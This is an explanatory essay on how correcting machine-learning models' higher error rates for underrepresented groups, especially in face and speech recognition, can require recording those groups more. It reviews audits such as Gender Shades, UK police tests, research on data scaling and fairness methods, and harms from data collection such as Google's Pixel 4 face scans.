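# When correcting a model's failures on a group requires surveilling that group more

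## What is the conflict between accuracy for a group and surveillance of it?

A machine-learning model tends to make more mistakes on people who are scarce in its training data. The usual remedy is to collect more data about them. But police and other authorities already watch many of the groups that models fail more closely than everyone else, and collecting more data can add to the harm this surveillance does. The clearest example is face analysis, which covers software that guesses a trait such as sex or age from a photograph and software that matches a face to a name.

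### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) made the best-known measurement of such a failure in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled photographed faces "male" or "female". They wanted separate error rates for women and men with lighter and darker skin, but the existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to this because they contained mostly lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of Adience, another test collection.

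"Gender Shades" used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Those parliaments have many women, and the skin colours common in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the human range. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

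| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The averages in the last column could look respectable, but they are misleading here. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and at least 61% of each product's mistakes. Poor photographs do not seem to explain this. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and showed both light and dark faces, yet every error Microsoft's product made on them was on a darker-skinned woman. The cause was harder to identify because none of the companies said what data it had trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that darker skin might go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training photographs.

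They called for more inclusive test collections and for companies to report and close the gaps. *Actionable Auditing*, by Raji and Buolamwini, ran the portraits through the same three companies' products in August 2018. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft reduced its errors by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Companies that were not in the first audit still erred on up to 31% of darker-skinned women. A commentary in Communications of the ACM cautions that this contrast does not prove the audit caused the improvement, though it does show that improvement was possible.

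Researchers also began to build more varied collections of faces. IBM built one, called Diversity in Faces, from photographs on Flickr, and people who had never agreed to that use sued, as Xiang (2023) recounts in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*. IBM later gave up face recognition, partly because of the controversy.

### Training data, test data and the gap between groups

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Test data are examples with known answers, used to measure how often the finished model is wrong. The developer keeps them out of training, or an outsider assembles them. The parliamentary portraits were test data. A face-recognition system also needs a reference database of named faces to compare with each new picture. A group that is scarce in the training data can still be overrepresented in the reference database.

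A group is underrepresented when there are too few examples of it to train a model that works on the group, or to check whether the model works. Too few training examples can cause errors. *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists under-representation in training images as one possible cause of false matches between different people. Errors can also go unnoticed when there are too few test examples, because a handful of faces cannot give a reliable error rate.

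A performance gap is a difference between groups in how often a model errs. If a model gets $w_g$ of the $n_g$ test examples from group $g$ wrong, its error rate for that group is $e_g = w_g / n_g$. One can state the gap between groups $a$ and $b$ as a difference, $e_a - e_b$, or as a ratio, $e_a / e_b$. For IBM's product in 2018, the difference between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men was 34.4 percentage points and the ratio was about 116. Microsoft's ratio is undefined because its product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The choice of measure matters when software improves. If two groups' error rates fall from 4% and 2% to 2% and 1%, the difference halves but the ratio stays at 2, so one observer can correctly report progress while another correctly reports a persistent bias.

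Calculating any of this requires knowing which group each test face belongs to. That means recording a sensitive attribute, a trait such as race, disability or sexual orientation that marks group membership and that the law often protects. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and a single category covers many skin tones, but they still had to record another fact about each person.

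### What recent tests find

The error rates of 2018 are out of date. Face recognition errors in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years, but the ratios between groups remain large. The Federation of American Scientists found that among the ten best systems in NIST's results, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Differences in cameras and labelling between countries may inflate such figures. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that it sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice.

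The rate of false matches also depends on the threshold an operator sets. A matching system scores how similar two faces are and reports a match only if the score is above that threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software British police use to search custody photographs, which they take of people they detain. Police hold about 19 million of these photographs and run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

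At 0.85 false matches became too rare for the group differences to reach statistical significance, and at 0.9 there were none. But at 0.9 the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people, so the stricter setting had replaced a gap in false matches with a gap in missed ones. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant group differences.

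A later test of a system that scans passers-by, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), found no significant differences at a threshold of 55. But only three volunteers set off a false alert at that setting, too few to reveal much of a difference if one exists. At 50, false alerts differed significantly by sex and ethnicity.

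Results are worse on the original *Gender Shades* task, guessing sex. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports a test of three classifiers on computer-generated faces. One classifier, DeepFace, was right on at least 98.5% of male faces. It was right on 68.7% of the faces that one image generator produced as "happy" women, and on 11.3% of those produced as "unhappy" women. Some of these errors may be due to the generator, if the faces it drew were ambiguous. But the classifiers also did worse on women than on men when the faces had no "happy" or "unhappy" cue.

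### When collecting data counts as surveillance

Surveillance is the systematic recording of people by a party with power over them, for purposes the people recorded do not control. Much data collection is not surveillance. Asking whether people can refuse, who controls later uses of the data, and what power the collector has over them can help distinguish the two.

The British tests combined volunteers' pictures with police custody photographs in one dataset. The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. They gave informed consent to further tests of face recognition for policing, and the Metropolitan Police keeps a record that lets them exercise their rights over the data. To fill out the reference database, the testers added about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 people, in roughly equal numbers for Asian,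 Black and white women and men. People in a police station can't easily refuse a photograph, and the police decide what happens to it and can detain them again. The fairness audit therefore relied on pictures that are surveillance on all three counts.

The parliamentary portraits are an intermediate case. The politicians had no say in this use of their pictures, but the pictures were already public, and the two academics who used them had no power over politicians such as a Senegalese legislator.

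Even when a correction exists, it matters who controls later uses. British police forces successfully lobbied to use a more biased version of their search system because the more accurate one gave them fewer suspects, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

### The objection to "active fairness"

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to a family of methods called active fairness. For example, a lender may use a model to predict which borrowers will repay. The recorded facts about a disadvantaged group may be poorer signals of repayment, so the model makes more mistakes on that group. Under active fairness, the lender gathers more facts about members of that group until the model's predictions for them improve. The privileged group's data and results stay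 the same, which proponents count as an advantage.

Cooper and Abrams object to making a model more accurate for a disadvantaged group by collecting more data about that group. They argue that the group then carries the whole burden of making the system fair, while the privileged group ends up with even less surveillance relative to everyone else. They point to a long American history of tracking Black activists, Japanese Americans, Muslims and trans people, and ask whether it is fair to record such groups further to improve one local measure of fairness. Some of the methods assign a penalty to each fact they collect, but the one Cooper and Abrams examine most closely uses the same penalties for everybody, even though disclosing gender identity does far more harm to a trans person than to anyone else.

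Active fairness collects more information about each person, whereas the response to *Gender Shades* was mostly to include more people in the data. The argument about burdens applies to both, though collecting one photograph of each person probably burdens them less than compiling a more detailed file on them would.

Lighter-skinned men were 59.4% of the people in IJB-A, so adding darker-skinned women to such a collection makes it more balanced. But it doesn't balance all the records that exist about each group. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that a group can be scarce in face datasets and still be a frequent target of surveillance. They cited an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by police and subjected to face-recognition searches.

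So the objection establishes that a fairness calculation is incomplete if it ignores surveillance. How much weight surveillance should get remains open, and surely varies. In an earlier version of the argument, *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) judged that extra collection would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage lending but might be more tolerable in healthcare. Cooper suggested treating surveillance as a constraint and asking how much of it is tolerable for a given gain in fairness. It might be tolerable to collect a few well-chosen facts, or nothing at all.

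### Seen, unseen and mis-seen

Xiang argues that staying out of the data offers people little protection, even if being recorded is a burden. Police have used face recognition on people of colour even though it works less well on them, and have sometimes jailed the wrong person. Xiang describes an irreducible paradox in which people want to be "unseen" by AI, meaning that its developers hold no data about them, but also don't want to be "mis-seen", meaning that the system gets them wrong.

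The British test helps explain how someone can be unseen in the training data and mis-seen by the police at once. When police search a database for a suspect's picture, a false match endangers someone whose photograph is already in that database. That photograph stays in police files even if the training data contained few similar faces, and the software may then be worse at telling that person's face from others.

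Xiang grants that prohibiting the technology is a simple solution for police use. But the same tension arises in much more ordinary software, such as a camera's autofocus or a self-driving car's pedestrian detection, and a pedestrian gains nothing when the car fails to detect them. Lawyers have often treated privacy law and anti-discrimination law as complementary, on the theory that a company cannot easily discriminate using information it does not have. Xiang takes biased face recognition as evidence against that theory, and she explores a right against being disproportionately mis-seen, in addition to rules about what data should stay hidden.

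Her argument does not refute Cooper and Abrams's objection. Recording people can harm them, as can leaving them out, and the same people may suffer both harms.

### The dilemma in four premises

The conflict can be set out as an argument:

1. The performance gap wrongs the group, and developers should close it.
2. Closing it takes more data about the group.
3. Collecting those data harms the group.
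4. No available method supplies the data without that harm.

If all four premises are true, a developer who closes the gap harms the group by recording it, and a developer who leaves the group alone continues to wrong it. Anyone who thinks a developer can avoid both must reject at least one premise, and each has a weak point. Whether an error wrongs people depends partly on what the system is for. The stricter threshold in the British police test removed the false matches without new data, although it missed more true ones. The case of the 401 volunteers suggests that some collection does little harm. Xiang also lists several possible ways to get the data without harm, including trusted third parties, privacy-preserving techniques, synthetic data and informed consent.

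## Does closing a gap take more data from the group?

Premise 2 is true of only some performance gaps, depending on why the model errs. Some gaps close only when the developer records more people from the group, or more facts about each of them. Others shrink when the developer changes the model, the sensor or how it uses existing records.

### Where a group's errors come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error rate into noise, bias and variance. Suppose a developer wants to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of people. The typical prediction for a person is the one that most of these models make.

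- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because two people with identical records can have different incomes.
- Bias is the error that arises when the typical prediction differs from the best possible one, often because the model is too simple. (This is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice.)
- Variance is the error that arises when individual models depart from the typical prediction because of who happened to be in their sample.

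Writing these as $N_g$, $B_g$ and $V_g$ for group $g$, the group's average error rate is $e_g = N_g + B_g + V_g$, and the gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$e_a - e_b = (N_a - N_b) + (B_a - B_b) + (V_a - V_b).$$

For yes-or-no predictions, however, variance can lower error. If the typical prediction about someone is wrong, a model that departs from it is right, so variance contributes negatively to the error for that person.

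More examples reduce variance because each person in the sample has less influence on the model, so models trained on different samples make more similar predictions. They don't reduce noise, because they don't add missing facts to anyone's record. They also don't reduce bias unless the developer uses them to train a more flexible model, because a straight line can't fit a curved pattern however much data there is.

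Only some of the remedies require new data. A developer can reduce bias by training a more flexible model on the data they already have. Reducing variance usually takes data from more people. Reducing noise takes more facts about each person, which is the kind of collection Cooper and Abrams object to. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a developer without extra facts can equalise the errors only by making some people's predictions worse than they need to be.

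Chen and colleagues tested this on census records of 32,561 people. A false negative here is a high earner whom the model classifies as a low earner. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. But when they extrapolated the curve to unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points remained, along with a gap of 8 points in false positive rates. Part of the problem was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that finer job categories might help, which would mean asking managers for more detail about their work.

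Groups with less data also don't always get worse predictions. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the clinical notes of intensive-care patients to predict which of them would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

### How quickly more examples reduce errors

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as the sum of a term that falls with the group's own examples, a term that falls with everybody's examples, and a floor:

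$$e_g \approx \frac{s_g}{n_g^{p_g}} + \frac{t_g}{n^{q_g}} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ (the previous section used the same symbol for test examples), and $n$ is the number from all groups together. The constants $s_g$ and $t_g$ set the sizes of the own-group term and the shared term, and the exponents $p_g$ and $q_g$ set how fast each term falls. The floor $\delta_g$ is noise plus any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

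If the own-group term falls as the inverse square root of the sample size, then $p_g = 1/2$, and halving the term takes four times the data, because $(4n_g)^{-1/2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_g^{-1/2}$. In general, halving it takes $2^{1/p_g}$ times the data, so an exponent of 0.2 would require 32 times the data.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. The table shows the own-group exponents and how much the own-group term would shrink if the group supplied ten times as many examples.

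| Dataset and task | Group | $p_g$ | Fall from ten times the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4: does the pictured thing move by air or land? | Animals | 0.47 | 66% |
| | Vehicles | 0.54 | 71% |
| ISIC: is a skin lesion malignant? | Aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 37% |
| | Under 55 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Goodreads: what rating goes with a book review? | History books | 0.074 | 16% |
| | Fantasy books | 0.020 | 5% |
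| Mooc: will a student earn a certificate? | At most secondary education | 0.14 | 28% |
| | More than secondary | 0.068 | 14% |
| Adult: does someone earn over 50,000 dollars? | Women | 0.018 | 4% |
| | Men | 0.21 | 38% |

Only the animals and vehicles come close to the square-root rule. For women in the census data, the own-group term falls so slowly that it is practically constant, like the floor. These exponents are rough, since quite different values can fit the same curve, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them as prescriptions. But they make it hard to defend a general claim that collecting more data from a group will fix the model's errors on that group.

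The shared term matters for premise 2 because people outside the group can supply the examples that reduce it. In the book, course and census data, the shared term fell faster than the own-group term for every group, with exponents between 0.37 and 0.63. In the CIFAR-4 pictures, the shared term was close to zero, so only pictures of animals helped with animals. The same was true of skin lesions in patients aged 55 or over, whereas patients under 55 also benefited from images of patients outside their age group.

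Where a group's own examples do matter, the formula can call for recording members of a small group at a higher rate than everyone else, even when the developer gives their errors no special weight. Suppose all groups have the same constants and exponent, and the developer cares only about average accuracy over the whole population. Rolf and colleagues show that each group's best share of the training data is then proportional to $\gamma_g^{1/(1+p)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is its share of the population. With $p = 1/2$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data, so its members would be recorded at about twice the rate of everyone else.

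More data can also make a model worse. One large study of harmless lesions supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in the skin data. When Rolf and colleagues removed those images, the model became slightly better at classifying images from the other studies.

Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot could show a developer how much data to collect from each group. They used 2,500 book reviews from each genre, and on average the pilot led to a better result for the worse-served genre. But the recommendations varied widely from one pilot to another. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history book reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

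### What the burden comes to per person

Training examples can sometimes come from outsiders, but test examples have to come from the group itself, unless artificial ones can stand in for them. The number of people needed to estimate an error rate $e$ to within a margin $d$, at 95% confidence, is approximately

$$m = \frac{1.96^2 \, e(1-e)}{d^2}.$$

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, $m$ is about 1,825, assuming a random sample with one example per person.

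The formula does not include the size of the group, so the burden per person is much heavier in a small group. Testing 1,825 people means recording 0.04% of a population of 5 million, but 9% of a group of 20,000. (The standard correction for sampling a large part of a small population lowers the second figure to about 8%.) If ten developers each ran their own test on the smaller group, they would need 18,250 recordings, almost one for every member. Sharing a test collection or accepting less precision would avoid most of that. A margin of three points takes only about 200 people, or 1% of the smaller group, although a test that size could not distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 7%.

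Training can require more data from the group. Suppose a developer already has examples from 1,000 members, and the own-group term follows the square-root rule. Halving the term takes examples from 4,000 members in total, which is 20% of the group of 20,000. Halving it again takes 16,000, or 80%. In the population of 5 million, 16,000 people would be 0.3%.

### When equal numbers are not enough

Bell and Sagun (2023) show in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* that a gap can persist on a balanced dataset, where every group supplies the same number of examples, and that it can be larger than the difficulty of the groups would explain.

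They first trained a separate model on each group and measured the difference in accuracy, which estimates how much harder one group is for that kind of model. Then they trained one model on both groups together and measured the difference again. Dividing the second difference by the first gives an amplification factor, and a factor above 1 means that training the groups together widened the gap. They attribute this to neural networks learning simple patterns before complicated ones, which favours the group with simpler examples.

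Bell and Sagun tried this on FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled with the race and age that annotators perceived. They gave every racial group the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages, then trained a common image model, ResNet-18, to guess age. The model was less accurate on faces labelled Black than on those of most other groups, and in all but one comparison the gap was larger than expected from separate training. For faces labelled white, joint training made the gaps smaller than expected. On photographs of household objects from around the world, joint training also worsened results for the poorest quarter of households, though Bell and Sagun could not give every group the same mix of objects in that test.

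Similarly, in speech recognition, Mojarad and Tang (2026) report that researchers balanced their Irish training recordings by dialect and still got unequal performance (*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*).

The remedy that worked best for Bell and Sagun was to put back the photographs of Black-labelled faces that they had discarded for balance, which gave this group about 1.6 times as many photographs as any other. The gap between this group and every other group shrank. If that result generalises, some groups would have to supply more data than everyone else to get equal accuracy, which is bad news for anyone worried about surveillance.

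### Using existing records differently

A developer who can't or shouldn't record more people can make the existing examples count for more. Reweighting multiplies each example's contribution to training by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. If a group is 10% of the population and 1% of the data, each of its examples counts ten times. Oversampling, which means showing the model the group's examples more often, has much the same effect. But both methods make a few people stand for many, so the model can learn their peculiarities as if the whole group shared them.

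Reweighting has had mixed results. It had little effect on the course and census data in Rolf and colleagues' experiments, and it made predictions worse on the book reviews. Bell and Sagun went back to balanced data and made each Black-labelled face twice as likely to appear in training. This narrowed the gap, but by less than the extra photographs had.

A more direct method is to train for the worst-off group. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

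$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's prediction is. As one group's error falls, training shifts to the group with the next highest error. Rolf and colleagues tested the method only on the two image datasets, since their version does not suit the other kinds of model. On those datasets, it reduced the groups' errors more than oversampling did and sometimes also improved average accuracy.

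Both methods helped most when a group was very scarce in the training data, but Rolf and colleagues found that neither helped as much as a well-composed dataset would have. The methods are still attractive where collecting new records would burden the group, because they provide part of the benefit without new records.

### Changing the model, the sensor or the task

A model's design affects the gap even when the data stay the same. In Bell and Sagun's main experiment, which used pictures of animals and objects, ResNet-18 had an amplification factor of about 1.19. LeNet, an older and simpler network, had a factor of 0.84, but it was much less accurate overall, so its lower factor is a poor reason to use it. Two changes to ResNet-18 look more useful. Widening the network brought its factor close to 1, and penalising it for reacting too sharply to small changes in a picture brought the factor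 below 1. Stopping training early made amplification worse.

In speech recognition, how a system compresses audio seems to affect the gap between accents. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems of similar size by their word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The error rate for the worst-served accent was 1.82 times that for the best-served in the system that compressed the audio least, 2.00 times in the middle one and 3.30 times in the one that compressed it most. But the system that compressed most had a smaller gap between ethnic groups than the one that compressed least, so the fairest design for accents may not be the fairest for ethnicity.

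The same experiments suggest that better sensors can help. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, the lightest compressor's error rate on Indian-accented speech rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its error rate on Canadian speech fell slightly. A microphone that kept out such noise would therefore narrow the gap without anyone recording more Indian speakers for training. Very bad audio, though, often narrowed the relative gaps, because the systems then performed badly for every group.

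Sometimes a model fails a group because of its labels, the answers it learns to predict. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might use past medical bills as the labels, but bills understate the needs of people who struggle to get care. Training on more examples of those people would reinforce the error. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, recommend that developers look for such causes at every stage of building a system before they choose a remedy.

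They describe a case in which investigators looked for a fairer model by using fewer facts about each person. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to an investigation of its lending model, which used information about applicants' education. The investigators found that the model approved Black and white applicants at different rates. They then retrained it with many different subsets of the applicants' data, and found a version with a smaller disparity and somewhat lower accuracy. The search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Still, it shows that a developer can reduce a disparity by dropping data. (This was a disparity in approvals, which is a different thing from a gap in errors.)

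### Starting from a large pretrained model

Developers now often fine-tune a model that someone else has trained on a very large dataset, meaning they train it a little further for their own task. If the original model already represents a group well, the developer may need few or no new examples of that group.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) tested how much a group's share of the fine-tuning data matters by raising that share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the dataset the same size. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

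Their explanation concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts each image into. If two groups' images produce similar numbers whenever the diagnosis is the same, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. They also prove a version of this for when the developer retrains only the model's last layer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between the two groups' representations for a given diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two fine-tuning datasets differ only in the groups' shares, a group's accuracy can differ between the resulting models by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the difference in their overall accuracy.

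A developer can measure that distance before deciding whom to record. Alloula and colleagues measured it in two radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Sex and race produced less separation than the type of imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray, so the researchers predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race would do little. It did little, while balancing by procedure or angle raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

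This is probably the best evidence against premise 2, but it has limits. The million images also came from patients, so some of the recording had already happened. The experiments changed the groups' shares of a fixed dataset and did not test the effect of adding people to it. Broad categories such as white and non-white can also hide a smaller group that does need more examples. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse the result to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

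### Does scale close gaps on its own?

If larger models and larger general datasets closed the gaps by themselves, nobody would need to single out a group for recording. Speech recognition is a good test because its gaps are long-standing and its systems have grown much larger. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, which suggested that it came from how the systems processed sound rather than from differences in vocabulary.

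*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, it compared mainstream American or southern British speech with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those the newest system's gap was back at the historical average. A test with 16 systems could miss a slow decline, but the reversals were large. A Meta system meant to cover over a thousand languages had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than the previous system in its series for speakers whose English is influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language.

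Metzger and colleagues think such reversals go unnoticed because developers seldom test for them. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports used a dataset designed to cover several accents. Metzger and colleagues used existing recordings for their study, so at least some of this testing can be done without collecting new recordings.

The 16 systems came from different companies and differed in much more than size. Ginjala and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing small and large versions of the same system. The table gives the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's, from the smallest version to the largest.

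| System | Parameters (billions) | Ratio between ethnic groups | Ratio between accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6, 1.7 | 3.68, 3.03 | 2.72, 1.82 |
| Whisper | 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 | 4.04, 3.28, 3.13 | 3.23, 3.15, 5.34 |
| Granite-Speech | 2, 8 | 2.53, 2.28 | 3.30, 3.74 |

Larger versions had smaller relative gaps between ethnic groups in all three families, but in two of the three, the largest version had the widest gap between accents. Whisper's accent gap widened because its largest version often added words that Indian-accented speakers had not said. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine systems that Ginjala and colleagues tested. The larger Qwen3 system got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong, far below the 35% reported in 2020, though the recordings were different. Its error rate for white speakers was 2.8%, so its transcripts of Black speakers are fairly good but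 still contain about three times as many mistakes.

Results for images also favour better data over bigger models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match pictures to text. Larger models were usually better at recognising ordinary objects. But on a test designed to mislead them with two false clues, such as a city car photographed beside a cow in the countryside, model size had almost no relationship with accuracy on the hardest combination. Accuracy on that combination was still related to the amount of training data and how it was selected. Models trained on about 2 billion carefully filtered examples averaged 79%, against 54% for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data. The test concerned cars, not people, so it bears on demographic gaps only by analogy. But a developer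 can filter pictures it already holds.

To understand why the gap for African American English persists, Mojarad and Tang studied two regular features of the dialect: shortening the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Across 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers, larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with either feature. Mojarad and Tang recommend choosing training examples that contain these features over adding dialect recordings indiscriminately. That could achieve the same improvement with fewer people recorded, though they did not test how many fewer. Some of the missing data may already exist. African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and common quality filters remove it more often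 than they remove mainstream American English.

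## What harm can come from being recorded more?

Some gaps close only when the group supplies more data. For those, the dilemma depends on premise 3, the claim that collecting the data harms the group. Harm can arise at three points. The people who collect the data may deceive or misclassify those they record. Whoever stores the data may lose them, pass them on or find a new use for them. Someone may use the improved system against the group. Preventing harm at one point may not prevent it at the others. For example, recruiting volunteers honestly does not stop a police force from using the finished software against them.

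*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) sorts the harms of collecting and keeping data into six risks. It discusses demographic data such as race and sexuality, which developers need to measure a model's errors group by group (a fairness audit), but most of the risks also apply to face and voice data. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each risk.

| Risk | Who bears it | Example |
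|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Individuals | Authorities can infer who lacks immigration papers from country of birth, language or contact lists |
| Wrong or ill-fitting categories | Individuals | Face datasets that offer only "male" and "female" misrepresent people who are neither |
| Use beyond what people agreed to | Individuals | The US government built a tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, then used it to choose whom to send home during the pandemic |
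| More surveillance of the group | Communities | Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after learning that it had passed this on to analytics firms |
| Misrepresentation of the group | Communities | The broad category "Asian American and Pacific Islander" hides worse-off groups within it |
| Private control over what counts as unfair | Communities | Insurers made it normal to charge people more because their demographic group is riskier |

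The last risk is that the people who supplied the data may be no better off. A company that holds the data also chooses which comparisons to run, and it can adjust its system until the system looks fair on those comparisons.

### How developers collect the data

In 2019 Google was preparing the Pixel 4, a phone that would unlock when it recognised its owner's face. Android Authority quotes Google as wanting the feature to protect "as wide a range of people as possible". This is a fairly good reason to record more dark-skinned faces, since owners benefit from a phone that recognises them.

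Contractors hired by Google through the recruitment firm Randstad offered people $5 gift cards for a scan of their faces. Several contractors told the New York Daily News that Google managers had directed them to target people with darker skin, along with people whom $5 was likely to tempt, such as students and homeless people, according to Wong (2019), in *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*. One former contractor said the team chose homeless people because they were the least likely to talk to the media. This happened in Atlanta, according to Vice's *Google is investigating why it trained facial recognition on dark-skinned homeless people*.

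The contractors invited people to play a "selfie game", in which they followed a dot on a phone's screen while it captured their faces. Randstad advised its workers to rush people through the consent forms and tell them the camera was not recording, according to DiversityInc. Many participants later said they had not known they were signing away the right to use their faces, according to Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019). *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* reports that the city asked Google for an explanation, and that Google suspended the research and began an investigation. Most of the key sources were anonymous, so the claims about what managers ordered depend on the accounts of a few former workers.

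If the contractors' account is right, nearly all the harm came from how the faces were collected. Google could have recorded the same number of dark-skinned faces honestly and for better pay, so the case doesn't show that recording them is harmful in itself. But it shows how a developer in a hurry may end up looking for people poor enough to accept $5. The AI Now Institute connects the episode to what the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls predatory inclusion, meaning programmes that include marginalised people but do them more harm than good. Andrus and Villeneuve similarly worry that when voluntary schemes pay for data, the people who most need the money will give up the most privacy.

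Collecting data honestly can still cause smaller harms. Asking people for a sensitive attribute may lead them to change how they behave on a platform, or to avoid it, especially if they belong to a group that others have targeted before. Guessing the attribute avoids having to ask, but it gives people no say in how they are classified. Andrus and Villeneuve note that people may start to reinterpret their own behaviour in light of the category a system has assigned them, though they think this is unlikely to be the main risk when the data are used only to check for unequal treatment.

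### What happens to the data afterwards

In 2013 Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Wilmington, announced a dataset of about 10,000 pictures of 38 transgender people. He had taken the pictures from YouTube videos in which they documented their hormone therapy, often to inform others who were considering it. Face recognition at the time might fail to match photos of someone from before and after the therapy, and Ricanek wanted to correct that. But the correction would also let someone connect a trans person to an earlier identity they might prefer to keep private.

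Ricanek did not get consent from everyone in the videos. Privacy International reports that researchers printed some people's transition photographs in scientific papers. After criticism in 2017, Ricanek said that he had shared only links to the videos and would stop doing so. Keyes and Austin later investigated the dataset's history in *Feeling fixes*, and Kayser-Bril summarises their findings in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*. In April 2021, anyone with the right link could still download the dataset without a password. It contained the videos, including some that their owners had deleted or made private. Ricanek had never asked his university's ethics committee for permission. Many of the academics who received the data had passed them on to students and colleagues without oversight, and only one of 16 reusers felt uneasy about the material and left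 it alone.

This dataset was tiny by current standards, but it averaged about 260 pictures per person and identified everyone in it as trans. Deleting a video from YouTube did not remove the copies. Even deleting every copy of a dataset might not be enough, because a model trained on it can sometimes leak examples from it.

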